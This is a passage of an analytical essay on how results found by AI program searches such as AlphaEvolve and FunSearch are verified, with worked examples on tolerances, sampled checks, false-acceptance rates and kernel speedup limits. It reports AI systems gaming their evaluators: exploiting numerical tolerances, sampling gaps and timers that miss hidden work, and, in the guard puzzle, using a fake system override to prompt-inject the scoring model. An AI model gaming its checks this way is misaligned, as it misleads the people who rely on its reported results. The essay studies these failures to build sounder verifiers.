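FunSearch's cap sets are the simplest case. A cap set is a set of equal-length lists of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. Any two lists determine the third that would break this rule, so a checker computes that third list for every pair and confirms that it isn't in the set. FunSearch's record set of 512 lists has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. The check involves no rounding and covers every pair, so anything that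 passes is a cap set.

A method for multiplying matrices has to work for infinitely many matrices, but a finite check can still settle whether it does. Multiplying two complex numbers shows why on a small scale:

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

This formula uses four multiplications of ordinary numbers, but three are enough: ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). The last product equals ac + ad + bc + bd, so subtracting the first two leaves ad + bc. The coefficients match, so the shortcut works for all values of a, b, c and d.

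The same principle applies to AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. Each of the 16 entries in the answer could involve any of 256 products of an entry from the first matrix and an entry from the second, so a checker compares 4,096 coefficients. If they all match, the method is right for every pair of matrices.

A correct method isn't necessarily useful. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that AlphaEvolve's method for 4 × 4 matrices multiplies complex numbers even when both matrices are real. Each complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the true count for real matrices is between 50 and 144. In theory the method still uses fewer multiplications on huge matrices, because a program can apply it to blocks within blocks, and the factor of three then applies only once, at the lowest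 level. But in the worst case, saving one multiplication in 49 at each level makes up for that factor only after 54 levels, when the matrices have about 3 × 10³² rows.

Davis also doubts the importance of AlphaEvolve's most publicised geometric result, which concerns how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, while the proven upper limit is 868. Davis, a computer scientist, leaves the verdict to specialists, but he suspects the two earlier papers that reached 592 are more interesting because their methods seem more likely to lead to further results. He also complains that Google DeepMind at first described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the record. The later paper on 67 problems includes the failures.

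Checking that a result is correct also doesn't show whether it is new. One of the 67 problems is to find small Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) in a space with finitely many points. The team thought AlphaEvolve had made a noticeable advance in four dimensions, then found essentially the same construction in a paper by Bukh and Chao. Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, suggests that AlphaEvolve may have learned it from its training data. The construction was correct and still led to a more precise estimate of the error term.

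Exact checks can also be slow. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers. Proving such a bound requires a network with no group of r points that are all connected to each other and no group of s points that are all unconnected. Checking every group of 10 points in a network of 100 by brute force would mean examining about 17 trillion groups. Users therefore have a reason to write a faster but more complicated checker, which is more likely to have bugs.

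Some problems about equal distances also allow an exact check. AlphaEvolve placed 112 points on a 64×64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had guessed that 112 was possible but hadn't achieved it after months of trying. On a grid, the square of every distance is a whole number, so the evaluator can compare distances without rounding. This doesn't work when the points can lie anywhere in the plane.

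### Approximate checks

A computer normally stores a coordinate to only about 16 digits, so an evaluator that compares distances needs a small tolerance, as KernelBench does when it checks kernel outputs.

Tao describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's verification code. His main example comes from Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve had to find a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve quickly exploited this by putting many of the points in almost the same place.

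The following example shows how this works. Suppose the tolerance is 0.000000001, or 10⁻⁹. Put ten vertices on a circle of diameter 1, five near the top with neighbours 0.00001 apart and the other five directly opposite them. These are the distances from the first vertex at the top to the five at the bottom:

| Vertex at the bottom | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| Directly opposite | 1 |
| One place along | 0.99999999995 |
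| Two places along | 0.99999999980 |
| Three places along | 0.99999999955 |
| Four places along | 0.99999999920 |

The largest difference is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the tolerance. The differences for the other vertices are no larger, so the verifier counts five others at equal distances from every vertex. In fact no vertex has more than two at the same distance, because a circle centred on a vertex can cross the original circle at only two points.

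The distance between neighbouring vertices is 10,000 times the tolerance, so a rule against placing points closer together than the tolerance would not have helped. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, interval arithmetic or a score that assumes the worst case.

With exact arithmetic, the evaluator stores coordinates as fractions and compares squared distances. This rejects the ten-point polygon, but it can also reject genuine solutions. For example, no equilateral triangle in the plane has only fractions as coordinates, because its height involves the square root of 3. Checking such solutions requires exact algebra with roots, which is slower.

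Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit that are guaranteed to enclose it. If one distance lies within 10⁻¹² of 1 and another within 10⁻¹² of 0.9999999992, the two ranges don't overlap, so the distances must differ. But overlapping ranges don't prove that two distances are equal. The method works better for conditions such as "these circles do not overlap", where one number only has to be larger than another.

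Georgiev and colleagues fixed the score itself. They took the four most nearly equal distances from each vertex, measured how unequal they were, and divided the result by the square of the polygon's shortest side. For the first vertex in the example, these four distances deviate from their mean by up to 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁰. The squared side is 10⁻¹⁰, so the vertex's error is 2.75, where a true solution would have 0. Halving the spacing divides both numbers by four and leaves the error at 2.75, so crowding the points together no longer improves the score. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons with three equal distances at every vertex, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

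Other evaluators failed because they checked a continuous object at only a few points. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator samples the wave sin²(100πx) at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. The wave is zero at each of these points, so the estimated area is 0, but the true area is 0.5.

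Another evaluator joined up points that it should have kept separate. The task was to find graphs, or networks, with as few triangles as possible for a given share of possible connections. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted each one as a point, drew straight lines between neighbouring points and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. But the true minimum bulges above those lines:

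| Share of possible connections | Proven minimum share of triangles | Straight line between the first and last rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0% | 0% |
| 7/12 | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| 2/3 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum. The team then switched to a more conservative score. Removing connections can't create triangles, so the graph in the last row guarantees only that 22.2% is achievable at 7/12. To get credit for a lower percentage, AlphaEvolve had to supply a graph closer to 7/12. With this score, it converged to the correct curve.

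The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve describes the sofa's route as a list of positions. If the evaluator checked only those positions, the sofa could pass through a wall while moving from one to the next. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor for the whole route. For a three-dimensional version, this gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84 for the same shape. Both are larger than the previous best, which the team estimated at about 1.77.

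The team did not certify every result this strictly. For the 593 spheres, AlphaEvolve reduced the total overlap below 10⁻²⁰, and the researchers then used a mathematical argument to turn the near-solution into an exact one. For spherical designs, which are sets of points that can stand in for a whole sphere when averaging certain functions, they accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸. Some of these sets improve on published bounds, but Georgiev and colleagues call them only high-precision candidates and leave the proof to future work.

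### A language model inside the evaluator

The same team also tried evaluators that contained a language model. In one logic puzzle, a cheap language model played each of three guards, who stood before doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third was truthful only about the prize behind the first door. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asks two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door.

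Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that logically guarantee $110, but they earned only $83 on average because the guards couldn't reliably answer questions such as what they would say if asked something else. AlphaEvolve then tried simpler wordings, which earned up to $94. Finally, it used a fake system override that ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110.

The exploits described so far began with an evaluator that accepted wrong answers, but here the evaluator scored a correct answer too low, so an exploit could score higher. In its notes, the model proposed "prompt injection" by name, so, like o3 in METR's tests, it described its exploit accurately.

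In another test, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden function by questioning a language model that had access to it. The evolved programs came to phrase questions so that the model's answers contained the formula. Restricting the model to "yes" and "no" stopped this, but its answers were often wrong.

### Circle packing with an independent verifier

In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) took more care with the verifier from the start. The task is to fit a given number of circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In a good packing many circles touch, so a verifier with any tolerance would let a program raise its score slightly by making them overlap. Sander's verifier shares no code with the packing program and has zero tolerance. It recalculates the sum and shrinks the circles slightly so that rounding can't hide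 an overlap.

The search used Claude Fable 5.1, ran for 15 iterations (counting the starting program) and cost $27.72. It beat ten records by 2.4% to 5.4%. Packomania, a database of the best known packings, accepted all ten new packings, which are almost certainly valid.

The records are weaker evidence for the search method. Sander's results show that the starting program broke all ten before the language model changed anything. That program accounts for at least three-quarters of the combined gain, by the totals in the iteration log. All ten records were for packings of 101 to 114 circles. The search set no record for 26 or 32 circles, sizes on which AlphaEvolve had already competed. The old records for the larger packings were evidently a weak baseline.

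### Have any of AlphaEvolve's bounds turned out to be wrong?

Other researchers have improved on several of AlphaEvolve's bounds, but this doesn't make them false. One problem concerns a constant that measures how many more differences than sums a set of whole numbers can have. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on this constant from 1.14465 to 1.1584, and two later papers raised it to 1.173050 and then 1.173077. The AlphaEvolve team also published a simplified circle packing that beat the record in the third decimal place, and others then improved the later decimals.

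*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* records later improvements like these, but no retractions. The spherical designs would be the first place to look for a mistake, because nobody had certified them when the paper came out.

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* sets a stricter standard for mathematical discoveries. A computer must be able to confirm a proof of correctness, or a human expert must certify the result, so a high score from an approximate evaluator is not enough.

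### Sampled checks

In online bin packing, the number of bins a rule uses can be counted exactly, but which of two rules ranks higher can depend on the items in the sample. Suppose each bin holds 10 units. The standard best-fit rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. A variant does the same but never leaves a gap of exactly 1 unit.

| Items, in order of arrival | Best fit | Cautious rule |
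| --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 3, 4, 7 | 3 bins | 2 bins |
| 6, 3, 6, 3 | 2 bins | 3 bins |

A search that tested rules only on lists like the first would select the cautious rule. A stricter verifier would not change this, because all four packings are valid and all four counts are correct. But the first list alone does not show that the cautious rule is better in general.

Even the outside benchmarks on which FunSearch's rules beat best fit cover only certain mixes of items.

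This also happens in pure mathematics when a program has to work for every size. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an n×n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The answer is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every n but scored it only on perfect squares. The program it found was optimal for perfect squares but inconsistent for other n. It still solved the original problem, which uses a 2025×2025 grid, because 2025 is 45². It used 2,112 tiles, while an easy construction needs 4,048.

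Testing a wide range of sizes can also mislead. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to find sets of N numbers with few different sums and few different products. For sets of about 32,000 numbers, it did slightly better than N^(3/2), the growth rate of the best known construction. The researchers analysed the construction and traced the advantage to the sets being small and to minor features that stop mattering as N grows, so the result was not evidence that a lower growth rate is possible. The computed values were correct, but even 32,000 numbers were too few to show the long-run trend.

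### A search for misuse detectors

Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to design probes for its Gemini models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the test data different from the training and validation data. For example, very long prompts and known jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards) appeared only in the test data. AlphaEvolve's search started from an attention probe, an existing design that weights some words in the prompt more than others.

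| | Attention probe | AlphaEvolve's probe | Hand-designed probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall test error (weighted) | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.64% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% | 3.03% |
| Missed attacks in conversations | 35.91% | 32.05% | 26.25% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 11.28% | 2.41% |
| False alarms on long ordinary prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% | 1.23% |

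AlphaEvolve's probe clearly generalised, since its overall error is lower than the original probe's on data unlike what either was trained on. Most of the gain comes from long prompts, where the original missed almost everything. But the new probe misses nearly five times as many jailbreak attacks, which a single overall score wouldn't show. It also isn't reliably better than the hand-designed probe, which did better 51% of the time when Kramár and colleagues resampled their results.

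The same project shows that an advantage on one sample can shrink greatly on another. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Compared with a version in the middle of the validation ranking, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, but by only 0.003 for the median design. The version with the lowest test loss was often much better than the one they had picked.

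### Was it the search or just the number of attempts?

Even without an exploit, choosing the best of many candidates inflates the winning score. Suppose 1,000 programs each have a 50% chance of getting any given case right, and an evaluator scores them on 24 cases. The chance that a particular program gets 20 or more right is about 0.08%, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is 54%. The winner would then appear to be at least 83% accurate, but it would get only about 50% of new cases right.

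A held-out test reveals this inflation, but it doesn't show whether the evolutionary loop, in which each program builds on earlier ones, helped find a good program. To test that, researchers need a control with an equal budget. If the loop evaluated 1,000 programs, they should compare its result with the best of 1,000 random or independent attempts.

This control is often missing. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, cite their own audit of 27 systems that automatically improve code or settings for recommending and ranking items. None ran an equal-budget control, either with random changes or with every attempt starting from the original program, and none reported how much its results varied between runs on a sealed test set. The audit covers only one field, so it doesn't show how common such controls are in mathematics or kernel writing. The 27 systems may still work, but their published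 results can't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of trying many candidates.

Yang and Shi then ran the missing comparison in 1,750 runs on nine tasks that involved writing prompts or short programs. Every attempt edited the best candidate so far in one condition and the starting version in the other. Both conditions had the same maximum number of evaluations, and they scored the winning candidates on held-out cases. Building on the best candidate raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points across the seven main tasks.

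In this experiment, the loop did much better than repeated independent attempts, but the tasks favoured it. In most of them, the starting version left out rules that the model could discover only from its failures, so revising a candidate that already included the rules found so far had an obvious advantage. The runs were also short, with at most 8 or 12 evaluations. Yang and Shi cite a study by Oved and colleagues in which the ranking of search strategies could reverse as the budget changed, so the loop's advantage might not hold in a search that tries thousands of programs.

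## How much does a discovered program's reliability depend on the verifier?

A discovered program's reliability depends heavily on the verifier, and more so the longer the search runs. If a verifier wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 1,000, and a search proposes 1,000 kernels and returns the one with the highest speedup, that kernel is more likely to be bad than genuine.

### The share of accepted candidates that are false

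Call a candidate genuine if it does the task and beats the baseline. Let p be the share of candidates that are genuine, and let f be the false-acceptance rate, meaning the chance that the verifier passes one of the others as a success. Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 is genuine, and that the verifier accepts all of these plus 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Out of 100,000 candidates:

1. The 1,000 genuine candidates all pass.
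2. Of the 99,000 others, 99 pass.
3. That makes 1,099 accepted candidates, of which 99, or about 9%, are false.

In general,

false share = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

What matters is how f compares with p, so the same verifier can be good enough for an easy task and useless for a hard one:

| Genuine candidates | False share if f is 1 in 1,000 | False share if f is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
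| 1 in 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 50% |

Searches for new records belong near the bottom of the table or below it. FunSearch found its record cap set in only four of 140 runs, but this low success rate was workable because its check never accepts an invalid set.

The false share also rises when the verifier rejects genuine candidates. If the verifier in the first example passed only half of the genuine candidates, the false share would rise from 9% to 17%.

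Trying more candidates doesn't change the share, as long as the user picks one of the accepted candidates at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a genuine candidate after N independent attempts. For a verifier that accepts every genuine candidate, it is

P(N) = (p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p + f(1 − p)

Here s is the share of all candidates that pass. The second factor is the chance that anything passes at all, and the first is the chance that what passes is genuine. With the numbers from the first example:

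| Attempts | Success with a perfect verifier | Success if f is 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91% |

The verifier's errors hardly matter with ten attempts, because the main difficulty is finding a genuine candidate. By 1,000 attempts, the success rate has reached its ceiling of 91%, and only a better verifier or generator can raise it.

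### Why choosing the top score is worse

A program search returns the accepted candidate with the highest score, rather than a random one. Real speedups are limited because any chip needs some minimum time for the arithmetic and memory traffic. False speedups don't have this limit, so a kernel that does no work can appear hundreds of times faster than PyTorch.

Suppose that every false speedup beats every real one. Then one false acceptance is enough to win, and the chance of at least one among N candidates is

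1 − (1 − f(1 − p))^N

For 1,000 candidates this is 1 − 0.99901^1000, or about 63%. The pool also contains about ten genuine candidates on average, but they score lower than an exploit that passes. With the same verifier, the risk is therefore 9% when a passing candidate is chosen at random and 63% when the search takes the highest-scoring one.

| False-acceptance rate | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
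| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

If a search tests ten times as many candidates, the verifier must wrongly accept bad ones one-tenth as often to keep the same risk of accepting at least one. To keep that risk at 1% across a million candidates, the verifier could wrongly accept only about 1 bad candidate in 100 million.

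A rate of one in 1,000 may also be too low for a kernel evaluator. In the AMD contests, 3.45% of submissions contained an exploit. At that rate, 100 independent submissions would have a 97% chance of including at least one exploit.

These figures rest on several assumptions. The first is that false speedups always win, but some are modest, like that of the incorrect softmax kernel that scored a believable 1.74x. If only one false speedup in ten exceeded what the hardware allows, the risk with 1,000 candidates would be at least 9%, and higher if some of the modest ones also won.

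Independence is the least realistic assumption. If one task in ten has a broken evaluator that passes 1 bad candidate in 100, and the other nine have perfect evaluators, the average false-acceptance rate is still 1 in 1,000. But a search with 1,000 candidates per task would almost certainly return a false winner on the broken task and never on the others, so the overall risk would be 10% instead of the 63% expected under independence. KernelBench looks somewhat like this, since the kernels that failed the held-out tests came from about 14% of its tasks. The average is of little use to someone with a single task, because their result is either nearly safe or almost certainly false.

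Candidates in an evolutionary search also descend from one another, which doesn't change the chance of a first false acceptance but makes further ones more likely. f can rise during the search if the model learns from the scores which shortcuts work. The calculation also assumes that nobody examines the winner, though most engineers would be suspicious of a 374x speedup.

Choosing the candidate with the top score sometimes works well. Iyengar proves that, with enough attempts, its success rate approaches the share of genuine candidates at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted candidates. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the best combined score from several weak verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject decisions by LLM judges. On GPQA, a set of science questions,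 it gave about 43%, which was worse than asking a single judge once. Those scores were meant to measure correctness, but a kernel's speedup measures only speed, which is easy to raise by leaving out work.

### Small errors and huge ones

Picking the best of many candidates inflates the winner's score even if all of them are correct, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The harm depends on how often very large measurement errors occur.

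If real speedups for a task range from 1x to 3x and the timer is accurate to within 2%, a kernel that scores 3.05x must be close to the best possible. But if the timer sometimes reports 50x for a kernel that hides its work, we can't infer the kernel's real speed from a score of 50x.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for scores that are the sum of true quality and an independent error. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, raising the required score eventually selects items that are no better on average than random ones. If extreme errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, raising the required score keeps improving quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors follow a power law, the measure and the goal can even become negatively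 correlated.

The theorem by Kwa and colleagues doesn't transfer directly to program search because it concerns everything above a threshold, which Li (2026) points out in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* is different from taking the best of N candidates. Kernels also violate the theorem's independence assumption in a harmful direction, because skipping the computation both creates the false speed and makes the kernel worthless.

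When scores contain ordinary measurement noise, it matters whether the search measures its best program again. FunSearch-style databases score each program once and store the result. Li simulated such a search with noise as large as the natural variation in quality between candidates. The stored score of the current best exceeded its true quality by 2.0 standard deviations after 32 evaluations and by 3.6 after 8,192. With a third of the noise, the gap still grew from 0.5 to 1.0.

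But true quality also kept rising in that simulation, and the search that used stored scores beat one that remeasured both programs at every comparison. A stored score can therefore guide the search well even when it is unsuitable for publication.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in real loops, in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the same 16 test questions were used in every round, the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points.

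### How far can a reused test set mislead?

Gallego, whose kernel searches often produced winners that failed on a held-out configuration, also proves limits on how far this can go. Suppose the evaluator draws N configurations at random and scores each program by its average over them. The program's true score is its average over all the configurations that could have come up. Let B be the width of the score range, and let k be the total number of bits of feedback that the search receives. Then with probability 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true one by at most

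r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

The proof counts the programs that the search could possibly have proposed:

1. Each proposal depends only on the feedback so far (and on random choices made independently of the tests).
2. With k bits of feedback, there are at most 2^(k+1) programs that the search could ever propose, including the starting program.
3. These programs are all fixed before the evaluator draws its configurations, so for each of them a large overestimate is just bad luck in sampling. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, bounds its probability.
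4. Adding up the probabilities for all the possible programs bounds the chance that any of them is badly overestimated.

Regardless of intent, a model's ability to cheat is limited by what the feedback reveals about the test.

In Gallego's example, a search runs for ten rounds on three configurations, and its only feedback is whether each new program beat the old one, so k = 10 and N = 3. With β = 0.05, r is 1.33B. This bound is vacuous because no score can be wrong by more than B, the whole score range. Guaranteeing the score to within a tenth of that range would take about 530 configurations.

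The real searches received much more feedback because each round returned three running times as 64-bit numbers. Counting every bit gives k = 1,920, which requires about 67,000 configurations. A search that tested a million programs and received one bit for each would require about 35 million configurations.

A vacuous bound means that three reused configurations can't guarantee anything, not that the scores were wrong. In this case, 70% of the winning kernels passed the held-out test.

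Far fewer tests are needed when the search gets no feedback from them. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 150 random configurations that the search never saw would estimate the winner's average score to within a tenth of the scoring range with 90% confidence, however long the search had run. Gallego's experiment used one held-out configuration per task, which can expose a failure, but a program that passes could still fail on other configurations.

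The upper bound applies only when the score is bounded, such as a fraction of the hardware limit, and the configurations are drawn at random, whereas Gallego used a small fixed set. More importantly, the "true" score in the theorem is the average score the same evaluator would report. If a timer misses work on a second stream in every configuration, it inflates the measured and true scores equally, so the theorem can't be used to detect the error.

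### Can a search reach that limit?

Gallego also proves a matching lower bound, so the upper bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. The proof assumes that a program can recognise which of several equally common groups a test case belongs to, and perform better on some groups than on others.

For example, take two groups, A and B, and a program that scores 10 points above normal on A and 10 below on B. Its true score is normal, because the groups are equally common. But if the evaluator's eight test cases happen to include five from A and three from B, its measured score is

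(5 × 10 − 3 × 10) / 8 = 2.5 points above normal

One comparison with the normal program tells the search which group is overrepresented. With m groups, it can sort them into m/2 pairs, ask one such question per pair and then combine the answers into a single program. This program is no better than the original, but its expected measured score is higher by at least

(σ / 8) × √(m / N)

where σ is the number of points that the program can gain or lose on a group. With 48 test cases, 12 groups and the largest possible σ, six yes-or-no answers are enough to guarantee an average inflation of 3 points on a 100-point scale. In simulations it was 14.

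A kernel in Gallego's experiment can detect the test case with just a branch such as "if the modulus is 3329", because it receives the configuration as input. The theorem shows that a strategy for inflating the score exists, but it does not show that a language model will follow it.

If the test values are hard to predict, the strategy mostly fails. Gallego shows that a program that treats L named values specially, none of which has a probability above μ, can inflate its expected score on N test cases by at most 2σL√(μ/N). For example, if a test has 2,048 cases and draws array sizes from about 100,000 equally likely values, a program that names 128 of those sizes gains at most 0.018σ. By comparison, with 128 recognisable groups, the guaranteed gain was 0.031σ and the simulated gain was about 0.14σ.

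This protection covers only programs that name individual values. A program can still treat all sizes below 50,000 differently from the rest, or rely on the data being evenly spread. The bucket kernels relied on even spread, and they slowed down when many points fell into one bucket.

### Can a weaker model catch up by trying more often?

A user who wants a correct program, not necessarily the fastest one, can keep sampling until a program passes the tests. If the tests were perfect, a weak model could match a strong one given enough attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024) tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as the standard of correctness.

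Weaker models produced a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the verifier. Many of these models couldn't match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o's first try was correct more often than their accepted programs were.

The false share also rises with the number of attempts. Easy tasks drop out early because the model solves them, and what remains is mostly hard tasks, on which a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It solves 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply the following:

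| First program to pass | Chance that it is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Attempt 1 | 16% |
| Attempt 2 | 42% |
| Attempt 3 | 58% |
| Attempt 4 | 62% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free. If it does ten times as much harm, the user shouldn't use this model at all. In the actual data, if a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the user should have stopped after at most five attempts with all four Llama and Code Llama models. If wrong programs do no harm, more attempts never hurt in this setting, but the gains still level off.

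Iyengar later confirmed part of this, but also found that wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests when they came from more capable models. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This and the finding that weaker models have more false programs can both be true, because Stroebl and colleagues measured how many of the accepted programs were wrong.

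A stronger model's wrong programs can pass the verifier more often even though a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Then 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong, because it makes far fewer mistakes. Because the verifier's false-acceptance rate can change with the model, anyone who upgrades the model in a program search should measure that rate again.

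Asking the verifier repeatedly may not help either. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500. Taking a majority vote over nine judgements instead of using one made wrong answers 5% more likely to be accepted and correct answers only 3% more likely. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

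Iyengar responds to the pessimism about resampling with a practical method, which measures the error rates on a small labelled sample and uses them to choose the number of attempts, the models and the amount of checking. On new tasks, this method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. But it needs tasks with known answers, which a search for new discoveries usually lacks.

### What a sound verifier still leaves open

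A sound verifier never accepts an incorrect program, so the top-scoring program is always correct, however long the search. But a sound verifier can still be useless, since one that rejects everything is also sound. Strict checks can also discard good work. In Iyengar's analysis, a software agent had one attempt at each of a set of real bugs, and filtering its patches through a language model cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

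Even a sound verifier checks a program only against its specification. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for cache heuristics, rules that decide which objects to drop when fast memory is full. All fifty evolved heuristics stored extra data about each object and understated how much. The evaluator still reported improvements of 3% to 5.1% over the rule of dropping the oldest object first. A verifier could confirm every cache decision and still miss the extra data, unless the specification also required an accurate count of the memory used.

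A sound verifier doesn't guarantee a fair baseline or a useful task. Sakana's 51x kernel was correct but was compared with a wasteful baseline, and its 124x kernel correctly solved a pointless task.

A correct program can still be slow in settings the search didn't measure. Gallego classified nine winning kernels as tuned only for the tested settings, and eight of them ran slower than the starting kernel on the held-out configuration.

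## How were the faulty results detected?

In most of the known cases, someone noticed a suspiciously large speedup and re-examined the kernel. For example, outside users exposed Sakana's false speedups by re-running the published kernels. Researchers have since made parts of this process routine by calculating the shortest possible running time, comparing repeated runs or having a language model read the code. None of these checks reliably catches a false result with a believable score.

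### Comparing the time with the hardware limit

A chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the hardware limit for a task, its shortest possible running time, is whichever of the two takes longer at full speed:

T_limit = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

In its revision of KernelBench, Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100.

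1. Each of the 4096² entries in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. That makes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations.
2. The H100 can do at most 990 trillion such operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
3. The chip also has to read both matrices and write the result, which moves about 96 megabytes.
4. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.
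5. The longer time is 0.138 milliseconds, so any kernel that reports less is not doing the whole multiplication, or the timer is wrong.

The calculation assumes perfect use of the chip and no delay in launching the kernel. Real kernels take longer, so even a time just above the limit is worth checking.

The same check would have caught the ReLU kernel with the 374x speedup. A real ReLU kernel has to read about 1.6 billion four-byte numbers and write as many back, 13 gigabytes in total, which takes an H100 at least 3.8 milliseconds. For a 374x speedup to be possible, PyTorch would have to take at least 1.4 seconds, but Scaling Intelligence Lab timed it at about 7 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues used an H200, which has faster memory, but not nearly fast enough to make a 374x speedup possible.

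A correct kernel can beat the limit if the task needs less work than the calculation assumed. For example, if the first 4096 × 4096 matrix is diagonal, a kernel only has to scale the rows of the second matrix. This moves about 67 megabytes and could take as little as 0.02 milliseconds, seven times faster than the supposed limit. Sakana's 51x kernel used this shortcut.

When a kernel's time falls below the calculated limit, Lin and colleagues check the kernel for cheating and the limit for errors. Their tool, SOLAR, calculates the limit for SOL-ExecBench's problems by tracing each PyTorch program and counting its operations and memory traffic. It uses only the sizes of the arrays, so it can't detect that a matrix is mostly zeros or that an output never changes.

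The check also can't detect a false speedup that stays within the limit, and even large ones may do so. On SOL-ExecBench, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how close it came to the limit (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel can be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times the minimum possible time. On such a task, a kernel that did no work could appear to be 100 times as fast as PyTorch without exceeding the limit.

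### Running the kernel again

In January 2026 Wafer described a kernel from its own agent for AMD's MI300X chip, with a reported speedup of 104x. The kernel combined a matrix multiplication, dropout (which sets some numbers to zero at random) and softmax over 16,384 classes. It stored one row of results in shared memory, a small, fast store for a group of threads. That row filled all 65,536 bytes that the chip allows, and two small arrays put the kernel 256 bytes over the limit.

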